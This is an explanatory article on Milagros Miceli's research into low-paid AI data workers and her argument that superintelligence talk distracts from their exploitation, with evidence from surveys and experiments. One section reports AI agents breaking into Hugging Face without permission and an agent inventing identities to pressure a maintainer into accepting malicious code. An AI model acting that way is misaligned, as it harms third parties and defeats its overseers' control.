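# Milagros Miceli on AGI, existential risk and the workers behind AI

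## Who is Milagros Miceli, and what is data work?

Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist in Berlin who studies the people who produce and check the data behind artificial intelligence. Since 2018 she has done fieldwork with workers who label images, moderate posts and rate search results, mostly for low pay and through contractors. She and colleagues have also argued, first in a 2022 essay for the magazine *Noema*, that talk of superintelligent machines draws public attention away from these workers.

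Miceli studied sociology and communication science at the University of Buenos Aires, then took a bachelor's degree at the University of the Arts in Berlin and a master's in sociology at Humboldt University. She moved to computer science for her doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin, where she now lectures. According to Sundance Collab's *Milagros Miceli*, she is also research lead at the DAIR Institute and heads a group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on digital society. *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025.

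DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, is an independent institute whose staff work from several countries. Timnit Gebru founded and directs it. She is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also works at DAIR. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, not DAIR. She wrote the disputed paper with Gebru and others, and later wrote *The AI Con*, a book on AI hype, with Hanna.

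All of them have taken sides in an argument about where AI is heading, which has its own vocabulary. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical or emerging AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, though definitions differ. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Miceli's own research is about data workers rather than any of these topics. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls sitting with young people in the slums of Buenos Aires as they labelled data, and meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria, some barely out of childhood, who labelled satellite images for drones. The research later included Venezuelans working from home for online platforms.

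### Four kinds of task

Data work is the human labour of generating, labelling and checking data for AI systems, and of doing those systems' tasks when they fail. Companies mostly buy it through online platforms, which split jobs into small tasks and pay per task, or through business process outsourcing firms (BPOs), which hire staff to work under managers.

In *There Is No “AI” Without Data Work*, the slides for a 2023 talk in Turin, Miceli sorts the tasks into four kinds, following the sociologist Paola Tubaro and colleagues, and gives a real example of each. In data generation, workers supply the raw material. One task paid $2.50 for a picture of the worker's own glasses prescription. In annotation, workers attach labels, for instance by reading a text and choosing between "Sexually Explicit", "Suggestive" and "Non-Sexual". In verification, they judge what a system has produced, for instance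 by comparing two lists of search suggestions and picking the better one. In impersonation, they play the machine. A user starts a conversation and the worker replies as "the assistant", using a supplied set of facts. Another slide gives the going rate for guessing the ages of people in pictures as $0.55 per thousand.

The Data Workers' Inquiry's current definition of data work, in *Our Methodology*, includes content moderation, on the grounds that moderators' decisions also train the models that detect hate speech. That is reasonable, but moderators' main job is to keep a social network usable, and some of the most harrowing testimony about "the workers behind AI" comes from them. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues say in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that data workers account for around 80% of the hours that go into AI development,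 but their source dates from 2019, before the present generation of language models.

### Who decides what a label means

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) followed tasks from the companies that order them to the people who carry them out. Julian Posada, then at the University of Toronto and now at Yale, studies platform labour. *Dispositif* is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of texts, habits, institutions and objects that makes one way of seeing things look natural. Prisons and universities are examples.

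The pair collected 210 instruction documents, the briefs that clients write for each task. They held 55 interviews: 41 with data workers, six with managers of outsourcing firms and eight with "requesters", the machine-learning practitioners who order the data. The workers came from three platforms operating in Venezuela, which the pair call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub, and from a BPO in Buenos Aires, which they call Alamo. Fieldwork ran from 2019 to 2021, partly in person at Alamo and entirely online for Venezuela. The researchers also signed up to the platforms and did tasks themselves.

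Their main finding is that requesters use instructions to impose their own categories, that commercial plans shape these categories, and that workers comply because they cannot afford not to. One set of instructions asked Latin American workers to classify faces as "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, Ambiguous", a scheme that made little sense to many of them. Gonzalo, a Workerhub worker, explained that requesters would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark him wrong if he did. In a task on gender, the third option, "Other", meant that there was no face in the box. One client's instructions for labelling street scenes covered pedestrians sitting on the ground, but the client had to send an update to cover people lying on benches.

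Requesters enforced these categories by threatening to ban workers who gave poor answers and withhold their pay. Tasksource put recruits through week-long unpaid courses called "boot camps", where, one worker said, trainers told them to think "like a machine and not like a human". A German engineer at the other end of the chain defined bad data for the authors: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

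The threats worked because of where the workers lived. Venezuelan platform workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was, by their account, about $1 a month. Platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost the money. Olivia, a diabetic who paid for her own insulin, told the researchers that the platform was her only source of income.

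Some of the evidence complicates this account. Alamo paid $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum in Argentina, yet everyone interviewed there was satisfied with the job, and several were proud to work at a desk after generations of cleaning and construction work in their families. Alamo's staff had organised and won fixed salaries. Venezuelan workers wrote Spanish guides for one another and warned each other about faulty tasks. The study also has limits. The researchers recruited platform workers through online worker groups and then through those workers' contacts, so we learn little about workers outside those networks. The study provides strong evidence of how requesters control interpretation, but the researchers did not train a model on the labels, so the link from narrow instructions to skewed AI systems is a plausible inference.

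In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2021), Miceli, Posada and Yang had already used early material from this project to criticize their own field. Researchers who worry about unfair AI usually look for bias, meaning a measurable distortion in the data, but the three prefer to ask about power. Their opening example is Facebook's "real name" policy, under which an algorithm cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans in 2015 because it classified their names as fake. Adding more Indigenous names to the training data might well have fixed the errors, but it would not have settled who gets to decide what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed such a policy at all.

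They apply the same argument to workers. Many researchers treat annotators' personal opinions as a source of error and try to filter them out. This assumes that annotators are free to act on their opinions. Melba, a retired Venezuelan, did data work to supplement a pension worth $1 a month. Someone in her position, who risks a ban for departing from the instructions, has little room to put her own views into a dataset. If the labels are skewed, researchers should look further up, at the people who wrote the categories. This is "studying up", a phrase from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who wanted her colleagues to study elites as well as the poor.

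This is persuasive about annotators. Miceli and her co-authors also make a broader claim, that all data is biased because no neutral standpoint exists, but this undermines bias research less than they suggest. They cite an audit by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini in which commercial gender classifiers misclassified darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as lighter-skinned men. Researchers can measure that gap and want it closed without believing in neutral data. But closing it would not settle whether a police force should have the software, which is the question Miceli and her co-authors want asked. They write that the search for bias is a puzzle that "distracts us" from who owns the systems. The *Noema* essay a year later makes much the same argument about superintelligence.

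### The Data Workers' Inquiry

By 2023 Miceli had become uneasy about her success. She writes that she had built a career on workers' stories while their conditions stayed the same. She decided to pay data workers to do the research. The approach is modeled on a questionnaire of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their situation. Gebru was the first backer to agree.

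A worker who joins becomes a "community researcher". Miceli and colleagues write that in the first phase each received €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level researcher at a German university, for 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months. The team trained them in research methods and paired each with an adviser. The workers chose their own questions, interviewed colleagues, managed a small budget and picked a format, such as a written report, podcast, comic or animated film. Local lawyers read every piece before publication because many workers had signed non-disclosure agreements.

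Sources differ on the project's size. The method paper reports 25 workers from ten countries and 21 finished works between 2023 and 2025. The Data Workers' Inquiry home page, last modified in March 2026, introduces 19 workers and describes the project as spanning nine countries on five continents.

Botlhokwa Ranta's inquiry shows what the method can do. Ranta had moderated content for Meta in Nairobi as an employee of Sama, an outsourcing company. She joined with three co-workers, but their interests diverged, there was some conflict, and each continued alone. Ranta, a migrant herself, wanted to know what happened to migrant women at Sama, whose right to stay in Kenya depended on a work visa. She interviewed female colleagues at length and turned their accounts, which include sexual, mental and physical abuse, into an illustrated booklet, *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*, though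 she had never attempted anything like it. Going back over stories of sexual violence retraumatised her, and the team brought in a therapist, later than Miceli now thinks it should have. During the interviews, Ranta learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts, unpaid rent and expiring visas. She and the team raised money, and eleven women got new passports and tickets home.

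The booklet is testimony about one employer, gathered by a former colleague. The Inquiry as a whole has a similar limit by design, since it recruits only people who already belong to a union, works council or other workers' organisation. It can establish that certain things happen and how they feel to the workers, but not how often they happen.

### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America study by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews with data workers in the United States. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which would come to $22,620 over a full year.

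| Finding among surveyed US data workers | Share |
|---|---|
| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay for time when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |
| Have health insurance through their employer | 23% |
| Regularly get tasks without adequate training | 87% |

The authors conclude that conditions familiar from poorer countries are also widespread in the US. The figures support this for insecurity and unpaid waiting, but the wage gap remains large. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) reports Posada's finding that Venezuelans earned as little as 50 cents an hour.

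In Europe, attention has focused on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026) covers a study of 35 European Outlier workers by DiPLab, a Paris-based research collective, and the group Reversing.Works. These workers score a chatbot's answers to real queries in their spare time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, DiPLab also found that Outlier's tracking file was detailed enough to replay a whole work session as a video. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries on 27 October 2026, alleging that up to 19 trackers follow workers and log keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports the company's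 position that it discloses these practices and contributors agree to them. No regulator has yet found wrongdoing.

Almost everyone who produces figures on this subject has a stake in it. A union co-wrote the American survey. DiPLab's researchers collaborate with Miceli, and The Left group in the European Parliament supported their joint report, *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024). On the other side, *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (Combs, 2025) summarises an Oxford Economics report, commissioned by Scale AI, in which many annotators called the job a stepping stone to a better career. Miceli also interviewed satisfied workers at Alamo, which suggests that this finding is not just public relations.

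The work has changed since Miceli and Posada collected their documents. Image labelling for self-driving cars was prominent then, and they came across impersonation only once. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* drew on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom were training language models by writing prompts or evaluating answers. Two of the Inquiry's newer reports, one from Kenya and one from France, are about impersonation.

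Companies now also want specialists. Scale AI promises its clients "verified domain experts", and Outlier recruits people with credentials in medicine, physics and economics. These people have other ways to earn a living, so they should depend less on data work than the Venezuelan workers, whose dependence kept them obedient. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada nonetheless describes gig-style conditions spreading to doctors and lawyers. Recruiting experts also doesn't guarantee that the work will require expertise. In *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026), Scale AI's gig workers said they had combed through Instagram accounts, harvested copyrighted material and transcribed the soundtracks of pornographic films.

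## What does she say talk of superintelligence hides, and does the argument hold?

Miceli's fullest statement on superintelligence is *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay she wrote with her DAIR colleagues Adrienne Williams and Timnit Gebru. *Noema* published it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The essay responded to a Google engineer's claim that the company's chatbot was sentient, a claim that had reached Stephen Colbert's late-night show. Williams, the first author, had delivered parcels for Amazon and organised fellow drivers. Because all three signed the essay, no line can be attributed to Miceli alone, though the passages on annotators match her fieldwork.

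Their argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligent machines "with their own agency and decision-making power" are far from reality.
2. Talk of such machines captures the attention of the press and the public.
3. The systems that companies actually sell run on hidden, badly paid human labour.
4. The talk therefore helps companies avoid answering for how they treat these workers.
5. People who work on AI ethics should put worker organising at the centre of what they do.

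Most of the essay is about the labour behind AI. It begins in 2009, when Jia Deng and his collaborators released ImageNet, then the largest set of labelled images. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform with the motto "artificial artificial intelligence", had labelled the images for as little as a few cents a task. In 2012 a deep-learning program called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest on this dataset, and companies have bought labels in bulk ever since.

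The argument then extends to moderators, warehouse staff and drivers. Moderators at Sama in Kenya had 50 seconds to judge a video, however long or disturbing it was. Williams and her fellow drivers buckled their seat belts behind their backs because fastening them up to 300 times a day would have put them behind schedule. The monitoring system only registered whether the belt was buckled. These are serious abuses, but the drivers are mainly supervised by AI. They supply some data for future systems, but their connection to those systems is looser than an annotator's connection to the model she trains.

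The authors also mention startups that hire people to impersonate chatbots, then cite a survey of 2,830 European AI startups in which 40% made no meaningful use of AI. The survey is good evidence of inflated marketing, but it doesn't show that hidden workers were doing the job instead.

The essay criticizes films, journalists and the sentience claim. It doesn't discuss researchers who study extinction risk or accuse companies of spreading fear on purpose. Others added those points later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which held that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations and lets technology executives dominate the debate. The paper calls this family of claims the distraction argument. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential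 risk.

### Two meanings of "distracts"

The word "distracts" can mean competing for attention. Readers, editors and legislators have limited time, so hours spent on killer robots leave fewer for annotators in Venezuela. Researchers can measure whether this happens.

It can also refer to a way of speaking that credits machines with what people do. Someone who reads that "the AI recognised a pedestrian" doesn't learn that workers spent months drawing boxes around pedestrians. A newspaper could stop covering extinction, report only on AI's present harms, and still write every story as though the software had made itself. So talk of autonomous machines might hide workers even if it didn't distract from anything. Williams and colleagues make both complaints without separating them. They open by discussing a distracted public and end by asking journalists and researchers to stop "misleading the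 public with narratives of fully autonomous machines".

### Are such machines still far from reality?

This was a fair description of the products on sale in 2022, but it is much harder to defend now. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, they can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated, without permission, to break into another company, Hugging Face.

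Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found something similar in agents running on an Anthropic model. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute said this was the first time that risks of autonomy and deception had appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

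The essay treats sentience, superintelligence and agency as nearly the same thing, but the events of 2026 show that they are different. None of these incidents shows that a machine feels anything or outdoes people at everything, but some machines now have agency in the practical sense that they choose steps nobody ordered.

Some critics reject even that. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said on the BBC that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's account. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Seth compares agents following their code to water flowing down a slope. That may be right, but something without intentions can still need controlling, as rivers do. The usual case for extinction risk doesn't depend on sentience either. As Swoboda and colleagues lay it out, it starts from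 the premises that specifying what we want a system to do is difficult and that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on, help with almost any final goal. A system could pursue these intermediate goals without being sentient.

Williams, Miceli and Gebru could concede all this and keep most of their argument. Capable systems still depend on human labour, including that of the contractors who now write prompts and grade chatbots' answers. But the way they depend on it has changed. AlexNet learned from images that people had labelled one by one, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that nobody labelled for the purpose, and workers correct the model afterwards. The essay's phrase "fueled by millions of underpaid workers" therefore fits the older method better.

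They could also reply that companies remain answerable for what their systems do, however capable those systems become. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes this argument about the Hugging Face incident. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented it, and calls talk of rogue machines a convenient excuse. She also denies that the models have autonomy or intent. Her case against OpenAI is stronger without that denial, because a company that releases something able to act on its own needs better safeguards.

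### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested experimentally whether the two compete for attention. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online surveys between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first survey had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

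The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth, a control group, read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

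People who had just read about extinction mostly rated immediate harms no lower than the control group did, which is evidence against the distraction argument's claim about attention.

| Rating of immediate harms | Survey | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
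| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, here corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the rise in the first survey is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop in perceived impact, the only result that fits the distraction argument, came very close to that threshold but disappeared in the larger third survey. The extinction headlines did, as intended, raise the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms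 than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. The text is more accurate in reporting no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The paper is still the best evidence available on the point, and it counts against the idea that one frightening story makes readers worry less about other things.

The experiment doesn't test the settings where attention is most limited. A participant can rate every danger highly, but an editor who gives the front page to extinction has to leave another story off it, and a foundation can spend a grant only once. The control group read nothing, so the experiment can't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about labour. It also covers a single reading, not years of headlines. The immediate harms named in the study are bias, misinformation, job losses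 and the like, and someone can worry a lot about losing a job to AI without ever having heard of the people who label its data.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that talk of doom captures the public's attention. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that nearer subjects such as jobs and mental health raise more concern. They want the public to press for AI regulation, so their finding counts against a tactic that many of their allies use. However, Williams, Miceli and Gebru were complaining about news coverage, and a story can fill the news without moving anyone to act.

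### What happened in policy

The better argument that talk of superintelligence is a distraction concerns governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society in Germany and Switzerland, argue that the existential-risk narrative is already shaping policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, a campaigning and research group in San Francisco, had published the warning that year. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and leading voice on existential risk, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models.

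These examples establish influence but not distraction, which would require cases in which a measure against present harms lost out. The authors offer no such cases involving data workers. SB 1047 is also an awkward example, because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also credit Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, though they call him an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

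British legislators have adopted the distraction argument themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords considered catastrophe less likely but impossible to rule out.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil make a stronger case in their main project, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, training data and politics. They mostly treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply keep growing. This is close to what Williams, Miceli and Gebru object to, though it concerns how people describe machines more than the competition for attention. The sample is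 limited, because the reviewers searched two databases in September 2024, using terms such as "rogue AI", and the field publishes much of its work elsewhere. A paper about extinction also needn't discuss wages. But how quickly AI will improve does depend on chips, money and data, so a forecast that leaves them out is weaker.

### Can people worry about both?

Safety researchers usually reply that attention to one danger from AI need not reduce attention to others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, argues that concern about one danger tends to increase concern about others. The post treats the Zurich experiments as conclusive, but they aren't. Fabrizio Gilardi was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

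Swoboda and colleagues give reasons for thinking that concern about today's AI systems is compatible with concern about extinction. Rules for current systems may reduce future dangers too, and frightening people about extinction would be a strange way for a company to escape regulation, since frightened people tend to demand more of it. The researchers conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some distraction may occur. Cleaning bias out of a dataset, for example, might be a priority for someone worried about today's systems but nearly useless to someone worried about extinction.

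They don't address data work. The present harms they discuss are mainly bias, misinformation, privacy, fraud and lost jobs. That is a large omission if their paper is used against Miceli. Concern about extinction may well leave room for concern about bias, but bias already had a research field, journalists and draft laws, and data workers had far less. The evidence that people can attend to both kinds of risk comes from subjects that already had plenty of attention.

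In the August 2026 interview *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, for example, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle (2026) that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Ibrahim also wanted attention for extreme weather, industrial waste and the fair distribution of AI's benefits. Ibrahim can evidently consider near and distant concerns together, but the interview doesn't mention the people who produce the data.

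Miceli's colleagues are still not persuaded that concerns about extinction and labour belong together. Senator Bernie Sanders, best known for his campaigns on behalf of American workers, hosted a panel on AI's existential threat. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) presented the panel as another stage in his "descent into doomerism". Miceli took no part in the episode. Sanders is at least a counterexample to the idea that anyone who takes extinction seriously must have lost interest in labour.

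### Who gets the credit, and who gets the blame?

The claim about misleading language has better support. In a 2020 experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants who read about an AI artist that worked by itself gave the machine more responsibility for the work than those who read about AI as a tool used by a human artist. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports more recent experiments in which wording that presented AI systems as agents led people, even those with experience of AI, to hold the companies less responsible for mistakes.

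The effect has limits. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible when they saw the AI as a leading cause of the harm. Adding a developer to the story mainly reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the human user. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, includes a call for controlled, long-term studies of whether such framing has lasting effects. A reasonable reading is that human-like language shifts some blame away from companies without making people overlook the companies' role.

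The blogger Sean Goedecke objects that it shouldn't shift any blame. If overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove that interns lack minds before blaming OpenAI. His logic is right, and it undercuts critics who think that to hold companies to account they must deny that AI can act. But the experiments suggest that many people don't reason this way. Florida's attorney general apparently does, since the state accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT from the public, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

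Changing the language is hard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety group, told Axios that it was "extremely hard" to describe the Hugging Face incident without treating the agents like people. The Associated Press has nonetheless warned journalists against doing so. According to Anika Collier Navaroli's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) in Columbia Journalism Review, it advises them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

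The answer to "Who built it?" will usually be a company. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) contains the most detailed proposals for better wording, but they also leave out the workers. For example, it proposes that instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a law should say that a named contractor uses a face-matching algorithm which a named developer trained on specified datasets. That would make it much clearer whom to sue, but the people who labelled the faces would be as invisible as before. The Noema essay's attention to such workers is still missing from most of the current debate. One exception is Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*, a newsletter essay on the same incident, which complains that talk of AI as a spontaneous force hides labour as well as the companies.

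### Does the case for organising depend on any of this?

Williams and colleagues want researchers to set their agendas together with workers, support unions across borders and publish findings where workers can read them. They cite Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers review the people who hire them. They also want well-paid engineers to use their job security on behalf of contractors. Their example is Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two Amazon designers who helped lead a staff campaign on climate change. Amazon threatened to fire them over the campaign, but did so only after they began organising with warehouse workers. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled. The timing fits Williams and colleagues' view that executives fear this kind of alliance most, but this is one case and the timing doesn't prove Amazon's motive.

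The argument doesn't require superintelligence to be far away. If a moderator in Nairobi deserves therapy and a living wage, she deserves them whether AGI arrives in two years or never. Miceli and her co-authors even expect that fair treatment would slow the spread of harmful AI, because companies could no longer count on cheap labour. People who fear extinction might have welcomed that slowdown, since some of them asked for a pause in training five months later.

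The demand that organising be at the *centre* of AI ethics is different, because it ranks labour above other concerns. That ranking is easy to defend if catastrophe is a remote fantasy, but if there is a serious chance of it, the authors need to argue why labour should still come first, and they don't do so in the essay.

AI's progress also matters to the strategy, because data workers can bargain only while companies need them. The authors partly recognised this in 2022, when they noted that Amazon's warehouse staff and drivers supply data for the machines that may one day replace them. If models learn to do more of the labelling and grading themselves, a strike by annotators will cost companies less, so rapid progress in AI is a reason to organise sooner.

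## What did she say during the 2023 pause-letter debate and afterwards?

In March 2023, five months after the *Noema* essay, the Future of Life Institute set off a much bigger argument about AI's dangers with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI lab to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and it has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

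The institute argued that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their builders could understand or reliably control. It asked whether we should let machines flood the public with propaganda, take over every job, or outnumber and replace us, and said "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't decide. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main players. If the labs couldn't arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, so that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), it explained that other AI research could continue and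 existing products could stay on the market.

The pause letter doesn't use the word "extinction", though its phrase "loss of control of our civilization" comes close. It discusses work mainly as something machines might take away. It doesn't mention the workers in Kenya who had sorted through descriptions of torture and child abuse so that ChatGPT wouldn't repeat them.

### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

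The letter's list of supporting research begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Its authors did not welcome the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, objected that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Her objection was fair, since the letter offered no way to measure a system's power.

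On 31 March, Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply through DAIR, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. According to its summary, AI's harms already exist and come from "the acts of people and corporations". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and "preventing exploitative labor practices".

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the reply at greater length. The authors agreed with some of the institute's proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also criticised the institute's longtermism. They listed worker exploitation and "massive data theft" first among the dangers, followed by synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They denied that the race between labs was "a preordained path where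 our only choice is how fast to run".

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both thought that a handful of companies were making decisions that belonged to everyone, and that those companies could choose differently. But they wanted different things. A six-month halt to training would not have changed moderators' pay, because existing products would have kept running, and paying moderators fairly would not have helped anyone find out whether the next model could be controlled.

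Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI needn't reach human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats such as climate change. On this view, someone can take existential risk seriously and still find the letter's emphasis on powerful future AI misplaced.

### Miceli's talks that spring

Miceli didn't sign the reply, but only the paper's authors did, so this doesn't show whether she agreed with it. She has no known public comment on the pause letter in English, Spanish or German. She was giving talks about labour at the time, several within days of the main events.

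| Date in 2023 | The wider debate | Miceli |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | | Panel at Stochastic Parrots Day: "On Worker Exploitation, Data Theft, and the Centralization of Power" |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter | |
| 29 March | The letter attracts wide attention | Talk in Spanish on power and bias in data work |
| 31 March | Stochastic Parrots authors' statement | |
| 4 April | | Talk at Torcuato Di Tella University, Buenos Aires, on why discussing AI requires discussing labour |
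| 26 May | | Talk at the Technical University of Munich on labour as a central part of AI ethics |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement on the risk of extinction | |
| 14 June | | Talk in Turin on data work |
| 6 September | | Essay with Adrienne Williams on hidden labour |

Stochastic Parrots Day marked two years since the paper's publication and, by DAIR's count, drew 3,300 people. The title of Miceli's panel closely matches the dangers that her colleagues listed two weeks later, and the panel took place five days before the date on the pause letter. So people around DAIR, including Miceli, were already making the reply's demand about labour before the pause letter. Her colleagues didn't necessarily take it from her, since the organisers may well have chosen the panel's title.

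The Turin talk came two weeks after the extinction statement, but Miceli's slides don't mention extinction or AGI. Her main conclusion is that "there is no ethical AI without ethical data work". She illustrates AI ethics with Groucho Marx's joke about having other principles if you don't like the first ones. Her modest practical proposal is a workshop exercise in which labellers write down what they need to know before they start, such as the project's goal and what the data will be used for, and who could tell them. She argues that companies favour quantity over quality, and that workers' expertise would improve both the datasets and the systems.

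None of the 22 talks she lists from March 2023 to June 2024 has AGI, superintelligence or extinction in its title. Titles are weak evidence, because she may have answered an audience question about extinction without anyone writing it down. She had an opportunity to discuss these topics in May 2024, when she joined a panel on data work and labour rights at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

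### An "inevitable crisis" or a "new Messiah"

On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed the warning that Ursula von der Leyen later repeated, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). In Scientific American that August, Miceli's colleagues Bender and Hanna were blunter than she had been. They argued that wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and other existing harms were the real threat, and called AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined".

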